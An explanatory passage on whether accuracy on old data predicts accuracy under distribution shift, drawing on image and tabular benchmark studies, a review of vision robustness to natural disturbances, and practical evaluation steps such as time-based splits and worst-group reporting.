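If the model that does best on old data also does best on new data, a developer can choose a model without knowing how the data will change. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that this often holds for images. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and measured the accuracy of each on both kinds of data. After they rescaled both accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the models fell close to a straight line.

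If the trend line has a slope of 0.7 and no offset on the probit scale, a model that is 90% accurate on old data would be 81.5% accurate on new data, and one that is 95% accurate would fall to 87.5%. The more accurate model stays ahead. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a related measure, effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on new data exceeds what the trend predicts. A method that only moves a model up the line improves its accuracy without improving its effective robustness.

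The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line explains. It was 0.997 for a new version of the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.996 for a new version of ImageNet's, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For animal photographs from new cameras, it was 0.88 among models pretrained on ImageNet and only 0.54 among models trained from scratch.

The relationship between accuracy on old and new data did not hold for tumour tissue from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the old data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new tissue. The fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise ($R^2$ = 0.44), but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images. So even for images, a developer has to check the relationship for each kind of shift.

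Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why the line appears. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, then moves the class centres by an amount $\beta$ in a random direction. For a linear classifier that is independent of this direction, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

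$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The possible departure from the line shrinks as the number of dimensions $d$ grows, because a random direction is then unlikely to affect the classifier much. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while the census income data have nine columns. Other things equal, the formula allows a departure about 18 times as large for the table. Real tabular data are not spread equally in all directions, so this only suggests that the linear pattern could be weaker for tables.

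The two tabular benchmarks seem to disagree about whether it holds. Gardner and colleagues report a linear trend with a correlation of 0.81, equivalent to an $R^2$ of about 0.66. Liu and colleagues found values between 0.04 and 0.84:

| Prediction and shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to changed meaning | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
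| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Most of the conflict probably comes from what each team put in one plot. Gardner and colleagues pooled all 15 tasks, whereas each row here concerns a single shift. Some tasks are easier than others on both old and new data, which creates a correlation even if accuracy on old data is useless for choosing a model. Three invented tasks illustrate this:

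| Task | Model A, old → new data (%) | Model B, old → new data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 → 85 | 92 → 83 |
| Medium | 80 → 75 | 82 → 73 |
| Hard | 70 → 65 | 72 → 63 |

The correlation across all six points is 0.97, yet choosing the model that does better on old data gives the wrong choice every time. A developer chooses among several models for one task, so the results for single shifts are more relevant. Liu and colleagues also plotted every combination of settings, including poor ones, while Gardner and colleagues plotted only the best version of each method. This may explain some of the remaining difference.

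Liu and colleagues attribute the weak fits to changed meaning. The two cases in which the mix mattered most do have the best fits, but one of them is artificial. Among the other five, the taxi data have both the largest share of changed meaning and the best fit, so something else must also affect the fit.

One candidate is errors in the data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make models with higher accuracy on old data do worse on new data. For example, a model may use irrelevant columns to memorise mislabelled records, then go wrong when those columns change. A lender with many columns and unreliable records of default should therefore be especially careful about choosing a model by its accuracy on old data.

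### Natural disturbances in vision

Even vision has poorly covered areas. For *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) searched for studies of natural image disturbances published between January 2012 and July 2021 and found 53. Nearly half of the studies they excluded dealt only with adversarial attacks, although their search terms did not mention attacks.

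Of the 53 studies, 38 concern image classification, four object detection (locating objects in a picture) and two segmentation (assigning every pixel to an object or region). A self-driving car depends heavily on detection and segmentation, so its developers had far less relevant research to use than the size of the vision literature suggests. Twenty-five studies tested only sensor faults such as noise, and nine concentrated on conditions such as rain or poor light. In 11 studies, noise reduced the model's accuracy by more than 20% even with the proposed protection.

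Some of the successes are also doubtful. Ten studies seem to have trained and tested their models on the same disturbances, and models trained on one kind of noise often fail on another. The review is now old and covers only peer-reviewed papers in a single database, so its count of 53 is too low for the whole field. The papers it missed don't explain the imbalance between tasks as easily.

### Steps for a domain with little research

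A developer in a domain with few studies should start by finding out which kind of shift has occurred. Training a classifier to tell old records from new ones is one way to check for a changed mix. If it can't, the mix has probably changed little. Detecting changed meaning requires new outcomes, but not necessarily many. If 25 of 100 new loans to self-employed people default, the true rate plausibly lies between about 17% and 34%, which rules out the old 10%. In the Puerto Rico case, 250 new records from the group with the largest change in outcomes improved the models more than 250 records chosen at random. A lender may have to wait years for such outcomes, which is a good reason to start collecting them early.

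Researchers should then compare any special training method with a well-tuned ordinary model. For tabular data, that means boosted trees with as many tuning trials as the new method. Almost any method can look useful when compared with a badly tuned model, as the DomainBed results suggest.

The test data should come from a later period or a different site, because a random split puts similar records from the same months and branches into both the training and test data, which hides the shift. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* reports the argument, made in the work on the TabReD benchmark, for splitting tabular data by time as a rule. A lender could train on loans from 2019 to 2022, tune on 2023 and test on 2024. Researchers disagree about which data to use for tuning. Koh and colleagues got equal or better results by tuning on data that had also shifted,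 whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did better with held-out data from the training sources. The WILDS datasets used by Koh and colleagues usually have many more sources, which may explain the difference, so a lender with dozens of branches can more safely follow their approach than one with three.

A model's accuracy may fall on later data because the new cases are harder, not because of the shift. Koh and colleagues recommend comparing the model with one also trained on the new data. When they did this for records of police stops in New York, the large differences in accuracy between racial groups and between locations remained, so they concluded that the data for some groups were noisier.

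Finally, the developer should report the accuracy for the worst group and the size of that group. If the group has 100 people and the measured accuracy is 80%, the true accuracy could be eight points higher or lower. The developer should also report results by group when testing on later data. In the satellite images, the differences in accuracy between world regions appeared only when Koh and colleagues tested the model on later years.
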